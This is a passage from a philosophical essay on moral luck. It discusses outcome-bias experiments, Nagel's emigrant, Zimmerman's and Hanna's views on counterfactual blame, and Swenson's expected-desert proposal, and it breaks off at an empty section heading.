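Otsuka's view answers the complaint that unequal blame is unfair to Brian, since someone who has chosen to gamble is in a poor position to object to losing. But it does not explain why losing should mean more blame, rather than just responsibility for a death he might have avoided causing. A lottery's prizes are set before anyone buys a ticket, whereas here the dispute is over what losing should lead to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, the comparison with gambling may fit the scope of responsibility (what someone is responsible for) better than its degree (how responsible they are), and the bereaved owner's greater resentment may be understandable without being justified.

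Hartman also defends unequal blame by comparing people who miss their target with people who never get to fire. But Moore's argument depends most directly on how people react to harmful results, and psychologists have studied those reactions.

### What people judge when they see both cases

In most experiments on moral luck, each participant reads about either a lucky person or an unlucky one. This design shows whether results affect people's judgments, but not whether people think results should affect them. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery (2019) therefore also asked people to judge both cases together.

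Kneer and Machery's first story resembles Nagel's example of the baby in the bath. A mother leaves her two-year-old son standing beside a bath for five minutes while she answers the phone in the next room. In one version, Anna returns to find her son drowned, and in the other, Beth finds hers standing where she left him. In one experiment, 196 people in the United States read only one version and rated the mother on scales from 1 to 7. Those who read about Anna gave higher ratings for blame than those who read about Beth. In another, 95 people read both versions and rated both mothers, and 87% gave them the same rating for blame. When Kneer and Machery asked another 89 people directly whether Anna was just as blameworthy as Beth, 87% agreed.

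The results were similar for a toymaker who does not test paint bought from a supplier with a history of lead contamination. In one version three children die, and in the other the paint is safe.

In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń (2023) ran ten more experiments with 2,043 participants. Half concerned a strawberry farmer who spends money on new kitchens for her workers instead of protecting their lodgings from floods. The others concerned a driver who tests a repaired car by speeding through an intersection on a normally deserted highway. He either meets no one or hits another car and injures its driver.

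The table shows how much a harmful result affected the ratings of people who read only one ending, and the percentage of people who treated the two cases alike after reading both. The effect sizes are in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Story | Effect on blame, one ending | Effect on punishment, one ending | Equal blame, both endings | Equal punishment, both endings |
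|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bath (Kneer and Machery) | 0.39 | 0.79 | 87% | 64% |
| Toymaker (Kneer and Machery) | 0.33 | 1.07 | 83% | 55% |
| Flood (Kneer and Skoczeń) | 0.70 | 1.18 | over 60% | 49% |
| Speeding driver (Kneer and Skoczeń) | 0.52 | 1.45 | 86% | 48% |

In every story, most people who saw both endings blamed the lucky and the unlucky person equally, but they were much less willing to punish the two equally.

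To find out why people who see only one ending blame the unlucky person more, Kneer and Machery asked 566 people about the danger in the bath story. Those who read that the child drowned put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% among those who read that he was fine. They did not think Anna had known or believed more about the danger than Beth. But they thought her more negligent, agreeing more strongly that she *should* have believed an accident was likely (an average of 5.72 out of 7, against 5.18). In the toymaker story, the outcome no longer had a statistically significant effect on blame once Kneer and Machery took judgments of risk and negligence into account.

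Kneer and Machery attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more likely once we know it happened. A more charitable interpretation is that an accident really is evidence that the risk was high. Kneer and Skoczeń tested this by letting people compare both endings of the flood story. About four in five then gave the two floods almost the same probability, which suggests that people do not think the ending should change their estimate.

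They also looked for ways to reduce the bias. Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the ending helped only a little. Describing both possible endings and then saying which one had occurred worked better. Telling people that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5% was also effective. With the expert's estimate, people judged the farmer about equally negligent whether or not the flood came. The outcome's effect on blame fell from 0.70 to 0.38, and in the driver story it fell from 0.52 to 0.40. More than half of the people in the flood experiment still put the risk above 5%, so some hindsight bias may have remained. But results may also have a small effect on blame that does not depend on negligence, which would give Moore some support.

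Overall, the experiments weaken his argument, which depends on people resenting Brian more because of the death itself. Much of the extra blame in these studies seems to come instead from a mistaken belief that the unlucky person was more careless. The experiments also suggest that Smith was only partly right about particular cases, since people can apply his rule to them quite consistently as long as they see the other ending too.

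Kneer and Machery conclude that if so few people would blame Brian more on reflection, luck in results presents no serious philosophical puzzle. This conclusion seems premature. Nagel had already observed that when people argue themselves out of blaming someone for their character, the judgment returns once the argument is over. If people blame the drivers equally while comparing them but then go back to blaming the one in the news more, their practice still conflicts with their principle, even if hindsight bias explains the conflict. A majority also cannot settle which judgment is correct. The participants were all in the United States, and Kneer and Machery acknowledge that people in other cultures might answer differently.

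### Why the law punishes attempts less

These experiments use stories about carelessness, but the gap between blame and punishment also appears in the law on deliberate crimes. In the United States, murder usually carries a heavier sentence than attempted murder, and in most jurisdictions Brian would face a much harsher punishment than Arnold. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why a criminal who "may be equally dangerous and equally wicked" should benefit from the accident that no harm occurred. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute adopted in 1962 as a model for American criminal law, prescribes the same punishment for an attempt as for the completed crime for at least some offences.

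People who believe in equal blame need not oppose the difference in sentences. Enoch and Marmor distinguish how blameworthy someone is from how others should react. Punishment also serves to deter and prevent crime and to express society's attitude to it, and courts can act only on what they have evidence for. Some of these aims may justify a lighter sentence for an attempt. A gunman normally expects to hit his target, for example, so the penalty for murder already does much to deter him. Other aims seem to support Hart, because a gunman who missed is no less likely to try again. Either way, a difference in sentences is weak evidence of a difference in blame.

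Similar reasons may apply outside the courts. Henning Jensen argues that if we blamed everyone who took a careless risk as harshly as we blame those who cause harm, we would demand a standard of care that hardly anyone could meet. So we can have practical reasons to go easier on Arnold even if he is as blameworthy as Brian.

### What a safe arrival is worth

Talbert and Zimmerman hold that Arnold is exactly as blameworthy as Brian. Moore and Otsuka hold that he is less blameworthy but still did wrong by driving drunk. None of them gives him credit for the fact that no child died, because he did nothing to prevent a death. At most, his luck reduces his blame and what he owes others. Talbert allows, for example, that someone who causes harm may have to compensate the victim, while someone equally blameworthy who harms no one, like Arnold, does not.

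His safe arrival is also poor evidence that he is a careful driver. Suppose that drunk drivers kill someone on one journey in 100,000, and sober drivers on one in a million. A death then makes the odds that the driver was drunk ten times higher. But a safe arrival leaves the odds almost unchanged, because 99,999 out of every 100,000 drunken journeys end safely too. Arnold could drive home drunk every weekend for years without hurting anyone.

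## The would-be collaborator who left Germany

Arnold hit nobody on his way home, but people can still blame him for driving drunk. Nagel's emigrant seems to have done nothing wrong. He is a German who moves to Argentina on business in 1930 and lives there quietly and harmlessly. If he had stayed, he would have served the Nazis, perhaps as an officer in a concentration camp, but he never plans to do such a thing and may never suspect that he would have. Suppose another man with the same character, the collaborator, stayed in Germany because his firm had no work for him abroad, and served the Nazis. By the control principle, the two men deserve the same blame because only a business posting separates them, yet most people would blame the collaborator far more.

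### Taking credit for luck

The emigrant might compare himself with the collaborator and feel pleased with himself. Kant, in *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason* (1793), rebukes people who do this. Their consciences are at peace because luck has kept their conduct from turning out badly, and some even see merit in being free of the guilt that burdens others. They do not ask whether they owe this to luck, or examine themselves closely enough to see that they might have behaved just as badly if "inability, temperament, upbringing, and circumstances of time and place" had not stopped them. Kant says people are not morally accountable for any of these things. He regards the self-satisfaction as a kind of dishonesty in which people first deceive themselves and then deceive others.

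Kant thought that people can be guilty without doing anything outwardly wrong, because he distinguished adopting a bad principle from acting on it. Someone who puts self-love before the moral law is already guilty of that choice, even if some other motive prevents every bad action that might have followed. For example, a man who tells the truth only because it is tiring to keep his lies consistent has a bad underlying character despite his good conduct. On this account, the emigrant is to blame for the principle he actually lives by, not for the crimes he would have committed in Germany, so he need not be as guilty as the collaborator.

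This kind of guilt isn't unique to the emigrant, either. Kant thought that all human beings put self-love first, and called this radical evil. Hartman (2024), in *From radical evil to constitutive moral luck in Kant's Religion*, explains that Kant held people to blame for it because each of them freely chose it outside time. Hartman argues that Kant thereby accepted moral luck in character, since people cannot fully control whether they have a disposition that human nature guarantees. If everyone has this disposition, the emigrant has good reason not to look down on the collaborator, but we still don't know whether they deserve the same blame.

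### Deeds as evidence

Some philosophers go further than Kant and say that we should judge the emigrant by what he would have done. Norvin Richards thinks that we already judge people this way. What someone does is often our strongest evidence of what he would do, so we can learn what the collaborator is like from his conduct, but we can only guess about the emigrant. We may therefore have no right to treat the emigrant as we treat the collaborator, even if he deserves it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richards believes that we should assess people for their characters, which lead them to act differently in different circumstances.

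Enoch and Marmor give a similar explanation, using two men, Green and White, who have each separately decided to kill a third, Orange. Green kills Orange before White can act. When White condemns him, Green replies that White is just as bad. White answers that this may be so, but that they will never know for sure. Enoch and Marmor find this answer annoying but highly relevant. They think most of our reluctance to blame people for what they would have done comes from doubt about whether they would have done it.

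This explanation is stronger here than in the case of the drunk drivers. A recording of both journeys could show that Arnold drove as badly as Brian, or worse, but no evidence could make us as sure that the emigrant would have collaborated as we are that the collaborator did. Enoch and Marmor also notice that people think worse of White than of the emigrant, although neither carried out the crime. They find this puzzling if only deeds count, but it makes sense if deeds are evidence. White came much closer to killing someone, so we can be more confident that he would have gone through with it.

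A simpler explanation is that White had decided to commit murder, while the emigrant had not decided to do anything wrong. Enoch and Marmor anticipate this and reply that one could easily construct cases in which someone comes close to a crime without any significant preparation or intention, but they do not describe one. It is hard to think of a case in which someone with no bad intention seems nearly as guilty as White.

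Doubt about what the emigrant would have done also cannot explain a difference in blame that would remain if we were certain. In the experiments on careless parents and drivers, most participants who saw that two people had behaved identically blamed them equally. If we were just as certain that the emigrant would have run a camp, we would think much worse of him and might not want him as a neighbour. Yet many of us would probably still think him less blameworthy than a man who had run one.

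### Blameworthy without being responsible for anything

Zimmerman thinks we should blame the two men equally even when there is no doubt. In his own example, an assassin named George shoots his victim, while another named Georg cannot shoot because a truck blocks his view. Zimmerman considers both as blameworthy as we normally think murderers are.

The emigrant, unlike Georg, had no plan that we can hold against him. He also made no failed attempt. Zimmerman accepts that the emigrant isn't responsible for anything, so the scope of his responsibility is zero. But he thinks its degree is as great as the collaborator's, because the emigrant would freely have done the same things in the same circumstances. Zimmerman describes such a person as responsible "tout court", meaning simply responsible, though not *for* anything.

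Zimmerman applies the same reasoning to luck in character. Perhaps Georg did not kill his enemy because he was too timid, or too thick-skinned to mind the man's insults, or deaf and never heard them. If Georg would otherwise have killed him, Zimmerman thinks Georg is as blameworthy as George. The only exceptions are traits that nobody could lack and still be Georg. It makes no sense to ask what Georg would have done without those traits, and Zimmerman concedes that luck may still play some part there.

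Hanna (2012), in *Moral Luck Defended*, rejects Zimmerman's view but explains well why people accept it. The corollary of the control principle implies that the emigrant and the collaborator are equally blameworthy, but leaves open how blameworthy they are. We can't conclude that neither is very blameworthy just because the emigrant has done nothing terrible. That reasoning would excuse every wrongdoer, since for each one we can imagine someone just like him who luckily never got the chance. To keep the two men equal without excusing the collaborator, we have to find something about the emigrant that is as bad as collaborating. He may be too deferential to authority and too easy to manipulate, but these are much smaller faults. The only thing left seems to be what he would have done, and Hanna calls the appeal to this the "counterfactual gambit".

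Some philosophers cannot understand how someone could be responsible, but for nothing in particular. The idea sounds less strange as a claim about character, since we can call someone a coward even if they have never been in danger. But Zimmerman is also making a claim about blame. He agrees that luck can affect how admirable or reprehensible people are, though he thinks it cannot affect how much praise or blame they deserve. He claims that the emigrant deserves as much blame as a collaborator, and a bad character alone does not seem enough to justify that.

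### Whether there is a fact about what he would have done

Zimmerman's view also requires a fact about what the emigrant would have done. Some philosophers who believe in free will deny that there are such facts. They think earlier events do not determine a free choice, so nothing settles what someone would have chosen in a situation he never faced. On their view, the emigrant might have put on the uniform, or he might have refused at the last moment.

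Zimmerman replies that there can still be facts about what people would *probably* have done. Suppose there was a 99% probability that Georg would freely have killed his target. Zimmerman leans towards saying that the two men are then 99% likely to be equally responsible, but also considers saying that Georg has 99% of George's responsibility.

Hanna objects that "probably" can mean two things here:

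- "It is probably true that Georg would have killed him" assumes that there is a fact about what Georg would have done and that we are not quite sure of it. This is exactly what Zimmerman's critics deny.
- "Georg would probably have killed him" does not assume this. But it doesn't follow that there is a 99% chance that Georg is now as responsible as George. It follows only that he would very probably have become so.

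The remaining answer is that Georg is 99% as responsible as a murderer. To test it, Hanna imagines that Georg gets a clear view after all and decides not to shoot. He is obviously not that responsible, even though he was very likely to shoot. Zimmerman's defenders could say that Georg's decision makes the difference. But then Georg was almost as guilty as a murderer until he cleared himself by not committing the murder, which Hanna finds absurd.

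How serious this problem is depends on what free will is. If people's characters and circumstances together determine their free choices, as many compatibilists believe, there may well be a fact about how the emigrant would have chosen. We also talk about such facts every day, as when we say that a friend would have hated a party. But as Hanna points out, Zimmerman can eliminate luck in circumstances only if there is such a fact in every case. Had he stayed in Germany, the emigrant might have hidden a neighbour or reported one, and either would have greatly affected his record. If there is no fact about which he would have done, luck has still affected his record, and Zimmerman can't correct for it by appealing to what he would have done.

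### Which circumstances count

Even if there are facts about what people would have done in every situation, it is not clear that all of them matter. Hanna describes Jimmy, who has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's. He knows that he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he makes sure not to drive past then. If people are as blameworthy for what they would do as for what they actually do, Jimmy is as blameworthy as someone who breaks the promise. This seems wrong, because he avoids the restaurant to keep his word.

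Counting only situations that people cannot choose to enter or avoid would deal with Jimmy only while the restaurant stayed in business. If it closed down, he could no longer choose whether to drive past it while it was open, and he would suddenly become as blameworthy as a promise-breaker. The restriction also fails to do what Zimmerman wants. If roadworks forced another man just like Jimmy past the restaurant and he gave in, the two would differ only in luck. The corollary implies that they are equally blameworthy, but the restricted rule gives no basis for blaming Jimmy equally.

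Perhaps we should also consider that Jimmy would avoid the restaurant whenever he could. He might then be only as blameworthy as someone who breaks a promise without planning to. Hanna doubts that the same reasoning works for praise. Imagine that Jimmy is a racist who would help a suffering person of another race out of spontaneous sympathy. He regards this sympathy as a weakness and avoids such people so that he never acts on it. It is hard to see why he should get any credit for the help he would have given.

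Hanna's other main example is closer to the emigrant's case. Jenny has grown up in a peaceful, isolated utopia, where she has not fully developed the traits that would help her resist tyranny. Partly for this reason, she would collaborate if she faced conditions like those of Nazi Germany. Hanna denies that Jenny is as blameworthy as someone who did collaborate, because those conditions are so unlikely and so far from her own.

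Hanna supports this by arguing that someone is to blame for an action only if there were strong reasons against it and they did not respond to those reasons well enough. Jimmy responds to the reasons for keeping his promise by staying away from the restaurant. Perhaps he should also work on his self-control, since he could easily end up outside the restaurant by mistake. But Jenny has no comparable reason to prepare for a dictatorship. Nobody can prepare for every conceivable situation, and she has not ignored anything she ought to have noticed.

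The emigrant is probably more open to blame than Jenny. He grew up in an ordinary country, where he would have seen people bully others and had some reason to think about whether he would join in. If he already despised Jews in 1930, we can blame him for any contempt he showed them, and perhaps for doing nothing about his prejudice. But we would be blaming him for how he actually lived, and a prejudiced man who would have refused to serve the Nazis could deserve the same blame.

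The verdict also depends on how much of a person's history we treat as luck. The philosopher Samuel Kahn, in *What Makes Circumstantial Luck Different and Why it Matters*, discusses Oskar Stöhr and Jack Yufe, identical twins born in Trinidad in 1933. Their parents separated soon afterwards, and Stöhr's mother took him to Germany, where he grew up Catholic and joined the Hitler Youth. Yufe stayed with his father, grew up Jewish and later served in the Israeli navy. Suppose that each twin would have turned out much like the other if their parents had swapped them. If we judge Yufe by what he would have done with the character he came to have, we may find little to blame him for. But if we also ignore the luck that gave him that character, as Zimmerman's reasoning about Georg suggests we should, Yufe is as blameworthy as his brother for anything his brother did, which few people would accept.

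### Guilty of nearly everything

If all possible circumstances count, almost everyone is guilty of a great deal. Kant mentions a member of the English Parliament who exclaimed that every man has his price, and comments that if every virtue has some temptation that can overcome it, then the apostle Paul was right that all people are sinners. On Zimmerman's view, we would then all seem to be already as blameworthy as if someone had paid our price.

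Zimmerman accepts that people are blameworthy in ways they have never imagined. He thinks they are praiseworthy in such ways too, since many would have behaved admirably in situations they never faced. This makes his conclusion less gloomy, but it is hard to see how to add up all the praise and blame. The emigrant and the collaborator might each have run a camp in Germany, rescued sailors if he had lived by the sea, and embezzled money if he had worked in a bank. What either man actually did would be a tiny part of the total, and we could not tell whether anyone was good or bad overall.

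Zimmerman could reply that we may be unable to know what people deserve, and that only a judge who knew everything could work it out. But Augustine concluded in the fifth century that God does not judge people by what they would have done in other circumstances.

Some of Augustine's fellow Christians wanted to explain why some infants die baptised and others do not. They suggested that God foresees how each infant would have lived and treats it accordingly. In *A Treatise on the predestination of the saints*, Augustine replies that God would then be rewarding or condemning "no life at all". Paul had written that people will answer for what they have done, and did not add "or would have done". Augustine allows that people do many things only in their minds, and he thinks God may rightly punish them for these. But such thoughts, unlike sins that people would have committed, are part of the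 lives they lived.

Augustine adds that if God could justly punish sins that nobody had committed, he could also forgive them. Later in the treatise, Augustine argues that punishing uncommitted sins would also make it pointless to rescue anyone from temptation. He quotes the Book of Wisdom on a righteous man who died young: "He was taken away, lest wickedness should alter his understanding." Cyprian, an earlier bishop, had written that death benefits believers by removing them from the risk of sinning. If God punished people for the sins they would have committed had they lived longer, dying early could not help them. Augustine also says that God foreknew only what was going to happen, which was the man's early death.

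Much of this depends on scripture, and Augustine did not defend the control principle, since he thought that unbaptised infants inherit guilt. But the argument about early death needs no religious assumptions. If the emigrant is as blameworthy as the collaborator, leaving Germany made no difference to his guilt. It spared the people he would have harmed, and Zimmerman can agree that this matters a great deal. But leaving also seems to matter for the emigrant himself. If he learned late in life what he would have become, he could reasonably be relieved that he never became it. On Zimmerman's view, he could be relieved for the people he spared but not about his own guilt.

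### Judging what people actually do

The main alternative is to blame people only for what they have done, including what they have decided or intended. Hanna argues that this is compatible with the control principle and conflicts only with its corollary. Neither man controlled which options he had, but each controlled which one he took. The collaborator could have refused, so we can blame him for collaborating. The emigrant did not collaborate, so there is no collaboration to blame him for.

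This gives the emigrant no credit. The philosopher Joel Feinberg wrote that someone deserves no credit for not committing a crime if only an accident prevented him. Hanna agrees, and says Georg is less blameworthy than a murderer simply because he has done nothing that would make him as blameworthy. The same is true of the emigrant, who is right to think he is less guilty than the collaborator. But Kant is still right that the emigrant should not congratulate himself.

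The collaborator can object that this is unfair, because if his firm had sent him to Argentina instead, he would be the one with the clean record. Augustine's view has the same difficulty. He says that a man who has long been righteous but abandons righteousness and dies a day later goes to the punishment of the wicked, although he would have gone to his rest if he had died before he changed. Augustine cannot explain why God lets some people live long enough to fall, and says only that God's judgments are just and that nobody can understand them. Someone who does not believe in God has to call it bad luck.

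Hanna replies that we are not being unfair to the collaborator if we judge both men by the same standard, what they freely did. People can distribute praise and blame unfairly, but they do not distribute blameworthiness, so it is doubtful whether the emigrant has received more than his share of anything. This is a good answer to the charge that our standards are biased, but a weaker one to the complaint that the collaborator faced a much harder test. That complaint, however, is about the opportunities the two men had, and it does not show that the emigrant has done anything as bad as the collaborator did.

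A person's dispositions can still affect what we think of him. In *Moral luck and moral performance*, Lillehammer compares four citizens. Two would help a stranger in serious danger and two would not. One of each pair meets such a stranger.

| Citizen | Would help? | Meets someone in danger? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Helps |
| B | Yes | No | Nothing |
| C | No | Yes | Does not help |
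| D | No | No | Nothing |

Lillehammer thinks we esteem A most, then B, then D, then C. We could not explain this ranking by deeds alone, because neither B nor D had anyone to help, or by dispositions alone, because C and D have the same one. The emigrant is like D. We should esteem him less than a man who would have resisted the Nazis, but more than the collaborator. This seems right as a ranking of esteem, but it does not follow that the emigrant deserves some of the collaborator's blame. He may rank below the man who would have resisted only because he has a worse character.

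In these cases, luck determines whether people face a test, but they control how they respond. Lillehammer points out that time and place can also affect how we should judge someone, whatever that person chooses. He imagines a European official in the early twentieth century who keeps his prejudices out of his work while his colleagues openly discriminate. We might reasonably call him a model of virtue. An official who does the same in the early twenty-first century deserves much less special praise, even though it may take him just as much effort, because people now expect it of him.

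Sometimes, though, circumstances affect only what other people think. Radoilska (2020), in *Circumstance, Answerability and Luck*, describes two nearly identical news photographs taken after a natural disaster, each showing someone wading through deep water with food from a shop. One caption says that a light-skinned person found the food, and the other that a dark-skinned person looted it. The second person is unlucky in how others describe him, but he does not deserve a worse judgment. By contrast, people who judge the collaborator more harshly can point to something he did.

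### Sneezy, Off-Target and Bulls-Eye

Anyone who thinks that the emigrant is less blameworthy than the collaborator accepts moral luck in circumstances. Hartman argues that they should then accept it in results too, which would make Arnold less blameworthy than Brian. He imagines three assassins who have the same intention and the same plan, and who each get one chance to shoot:

- Sneezy has a sneezing fit at the crucial moment and cannot pull the trigger.
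- Off-Target shoots, but a bird flies into the path of the bullet.
- Bulls-Eye shoots and kills the victim.

Hartman says that if luck in circumstances affects blame, Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target, even though Sneezy would have fired if she had not sneezed. But Off-Target differs from Bulls-Eye in much the same way as Sneezy differs from Off-Target. In each pair, the two women want and plan the same thing, and an accident stops one from getting as far as the other. Hartman concludes that we have reason to think Off-Target less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye. His argument is an analogy, so its strength depends on how alike the two pairs are.

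Eduardo Rivera-López replies that we should accept moral luck only where we could not hold people responsible without it. People always act in some circumstances, so we have to accept luck in circumstances. But we can hold people responsible for what they do however it turns out, so we do not have to accept luck in results. Hartman answers that Rivera-López simply assumes that we should accept luck only where we must. Kahn also doubts that circumstances and results differ in this way, because people cannot act for a purpose without the possibility of results. The fact that everyone acts in some circumstances also does not show that people in different circumstances must deserve different amounts of blame. Zimmerman denies that they do, and he still holds people responsible.

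Kahn offers a better reason for treating the two pairs differently. Off-Target controlled whether she fired, and Sneezy did not fire, so we can blame Off-Target for something Sneezy never did. But Off-Target and Bulls-Eye both fired, and neither controlled whether a bird would get in the way. So Kahn thinks someone could consistently accept moral luck in circumstances and reject it in results.

Lillehammer comes close to the opposite conclusion. Luck in results affects people only after they have chosen to do something, as Arnold and Brian chose to drive, whereas luck in circumstances need not depend on any choice. He therefore thinks that accepting luck in circumstances departs further from the control principle, and that people who accept it have no conclusive reason to reject luck in results. The disagreement seems to come from the two forms of the principle. Kahn's argument works well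 if the principle is just that we should judge people only for things they control. Lillehammer's is stronger if we also accept the corollary that we should never judge two people differently because of luck alone. But someone who blames the collaborator more than the emigrant has already given up the corollary, so Kahn's argument is more useful here.

Dana Nelkin questions Hartman's first step. Luck in circumstances may affect blame in some cases but not others, and it is not obvious that Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target, since Sneezy had decided to kill someone and only a sneeze stopped her. It is much more plausible that the emigrant is less blameworthy than the collaborator, or that Jenny is. But if Hartman used one of those pairs instead, the analogy would be weaker, because Off-Target and Bulls-Eye both tried to kill someone, while the emigrant never tried or intended to do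 what the collaborator did. Anna Nyman argues that the analogy is too weak even with Hartman's own assassins.

Nelkin's reply is probably the most damaging, because it suggests that philosophers have grouped two very different kinds of case together as circumstantial luck. Some people have already decided to do wrong when luck stops them, while others never make a decision. Judge Bell could be either. If Bell had firmly decided to take the first bribe anyone offered, but nobody offered one, Bell would be like Sneezy and could be almost as blameworthy as Judge Cole, who took the money. If Bell never thought about bribes but would have taken one if offered, Bell would be more like the emigrant.

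## Two walkers and one drowning child

The emigrant avoided a test he would have failed, but luck can also keep people from tests they would probably have passed. David Hume thought this did not make them any less virtuous. "Virtue in rags is still virtue," he wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), and people still love a good man whom misfortune has left in a dungeon or a desert, where he is no use to anyone. Hume compared this to the pleasure people take in fertile, uninhabited land because they imagine how happy it would make anyone who lived there. He admitted that a good character moves people more when it does good, but he denied that they think it more virtuous for that reason.

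In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith described a similar man, who has noble and generous feelings but has done nothing important, only because he never had an opportunity to serve. Smith thought that if this man asked for a great reward, we could reasonably ask what he had done and tell him, "We esteem you, and love you; but we owe you nothing." Smith thought it would be wonderfully kind to reward him anyway, but that punishing people for their feelings alone would be tyranny.

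Hume and Smith can both be right, because Hume is describing how good the man is and Smith is describing what other people owe him. But the man may still feel that he has missed something. Smith also mentions a general whose envious rivals stop him from winning a great victory. The general regrets it for the rest of his life, both for his country's sake and because the victory would have added to his own merit.

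The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Philip Swenson's example of two walkers, which raises the same question. Alice and Claire each walk along a river. Alice comes across a drowning child and rescues him. Claire meets nobody, though she would probably have rescued a child too. It seems unfair that Claire had no chance to earn praise, but she also had no chance to leave a child to drown, so she may have been lucky.

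### More credit for harder choices

Roger Crisp's *Moral Luck and Equality of Moral Opportunity* (2017) defends the view that morality judges only what people will, which includes what they intend, decide and choose. Crisp considers the objection that judging people this way is deeply unfair. Suppose God gives everyone commands and punishes disobedience in the afterlife. If everyone found the commands equally easy to keep, nobody could complain of a worse chance than others had. In reality, avoiding terrible acts was much easier for the German who left than for the one who stayed.

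Crisp's partial answer is that a harder choice may earn more praise if the person gets it right, and getting it wrong may be a lesser wrong. The man who stayed in Germany faced a harder test, so he could also have earned more credit by passing it.

Crisp does not claim that this makes people's opportunities equal. He discusses the philosopher Ralf Bader's suggestion that the best option open to each person might have the same moral worth, whatever that option is. Joining the White Rose, a group that secretly distributed leaflets against the Nazis, would then be worth no more than helping to teach reading at a school in Argentina. Crisp replies that people have equal opportunities only if taking them requires equal sacrifice, and members of the White Rose risked execution. He concludes that whether opportunities are equal does not matter, because how much punishment a wrongdoer deserves should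 not depend on what opportunities other people had.

### The expected-desert calculation

In 2022 Swenson developed Crisp's suggestion into a more ambitious proposal that everyone has equally good prospects of earning praise and avoiding blame. In *Moral Luck, Free Will Theodicies, and Theological Determinism*, he measures these prospects by expected desert, which is roughly the average amount a person would deserve if the same situation arose many times, with praise counted as positive and blame as negative.

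Suppose Alice has a 90% chance of rescuing the child, which would earn her 10 units of praise, and a 10% chance of not doing so, which would earn her 90 units of blame. Her expected desert is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. Claire has no choice to make, so her expected desert is also zero. After the rescue Alice has 10 units and Claire has none, but Swenson thinks this difference is fair because only Alice's free choice raised her above zero.

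The common level has to be zero because some people never make a morally significant choice and so never earn anything. If a situation offered more than zero on average, people who missed it would be at a disadvantage. Swenson is discussing only earned desert, and he allows that everyone may deserve a good life just by being born.

The general rule follows from setting expected desert to zero. If *p* is the chance that someone will act well, then

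*p* × praise − (1 − *p*) × blame = 0,

and therefore

praise = blame × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

This gives the ratio of praise to blame but not the amount of either. One could hold the blame for letting a child drown at 90 units for everybody and adjust only the praise. Or one could keep the total of the two at 100, so that praise falls and blame rises as good conduct becomes more likely, which is closer to what Crisp had in mind. The two methods agree about Alice, but not about most other people:

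| Chance of acting well | Praise, if blame is always 90 | Praise, if the total is 100 | Blame, if the total is 100 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 810 | 90 | 10 |
| 50% | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 1 | 99 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Swenson's own numbers fit neither method exactly. He imagines that Abe and Chase each hear that they will receive $10,000 if they commit a murder. Abe is strongly tempted and 50% likely to do it, and would deserve 25 units of praise for refusing or 25 of blame for killing. Chase is naturally virtuous and only 10% likely to do it, and would deserve 10 units of praise or 90 of blame. Both men have an expected desert of zero, but Chase would deserve more than three times as much blame as Abe for the same murder.

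### Why reliable people earn so little

The more reliable Alice is, the less praise she earns for each rescue. If she were 99% likely to save the child, she would earn only about one unit. Swenson accepts this, and paraphrases the Gospel of Luke: "To whom much is given, much is required." He also accepts that a being who cannot do wrong, as many people understand God to be, cannot earn any praise. In *Philosophy professor examines ramifications of moral luck*, an article from William & Mary, his university at the time, he says God seems to have "awesome moral luck". Swenson explains that how virtuous someone is often differs from how much praise they deserve. People can admire God's perfect virtue, or a reliable person's excellent character, without thinking that either deserves credit for it.

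This is reasonable to say about Alice's character if she was born dependable, and Swenson's examples concern such natural virtue. If she had worked to become dependable, she could have earned praise for that earlier effort.

The results for unreliable people are harder to accept. Suppose that Alice comes across ten drowning children over the years, and so does a callous man who has only a 10% chance of rescuing each one. Both act exactly as these odds would lead us to expect. If praise and blame always total 100, the result is:

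- Alice saves nine children and lets one drown. She earns 9 × 10 = 90 units of praise and 90 of blame, which makes zero.
- The callous man saves one child and lets nine drown. He earns 90 units of praise and 9 × 10 = 90 of blame, which also makes zero.

Choosing different amounts would not help, because anyone who acts in line with their odds ends up at zero under the rule. In effect, the rule rewards people for doing better than their own characters made likely, rather than for acting well. Swenson can reply that Alice is much more virtuous than the callous man and has done much more good. But if we ask Smith's question, what each of them has done, Alice has saved eight more children than he has, and it is hard to believe that this makes no difference to what she deserves.

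The trouble seems to come from replacing difficulty with probability. Crisp suggested giving extra credit for hard choices. If the callous man were terrified of water, we might well admire him for the one rescue and be gentler about the others. But he may be a strong swimmer who just doesn't care whether children drown. A rescue is then unlikely, but not difficult in a way that calls for sympathy. Even if ease reduces credit, it does not follow that indifference should increase it. Yet Swenson cannot easily exclude such a man, because nobody chooses to be born callous, and the proposal is meant to offset bad luck in character as well as in circumstances.

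### The walker who never looks up

Swenson's claim that only free choices raise or lower a person's expected desert also runs into difficulty with careless omissions. Suppose a third walker, Dora, is so absorbed in her thoughts that she passes the drowning child without noticing him. She never decides to leave him there, but many people would still blame her if she ought to have been paying more attention. Now suppose Claire is just as absorbed, but there is no child on her stretch of the river. Claire's score is zero and Dora's is negative, although neither made a choice about a child and they differ only in that Dora had an opportunity to save one.

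The Stanford Encyclopedia raises this objection, citing work by Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless. It concludes that Swenson's proposal is better understood as removing unfairness than as removing luck, because something that neither Dora nor Claire controlled makes Dora more blameworthy.

Swenson could look for an earlier choice to blame Dora for, such as ignoring a warning that children often fall in there. But people often forget or fail to notice things without having made any such choice. The William & Mary article gives his example of someone who promises to pick up milk on the way home and never thinks of it during the drive. He leaves open whether this person is responsible. If the person isn't, the proposal can stand, but we have to stop blaming people for much ordinary carelessness.

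He could also try to include the chance of noticing in the calculation. If Dora had been likely enough to notice the child, and would have earned enough praise for rescuing him, her expected desert might still have been zero at the start of her walk. But then a lapse of attention, not a free choice, would have taken her below zero.

### Choices that earlier events settle

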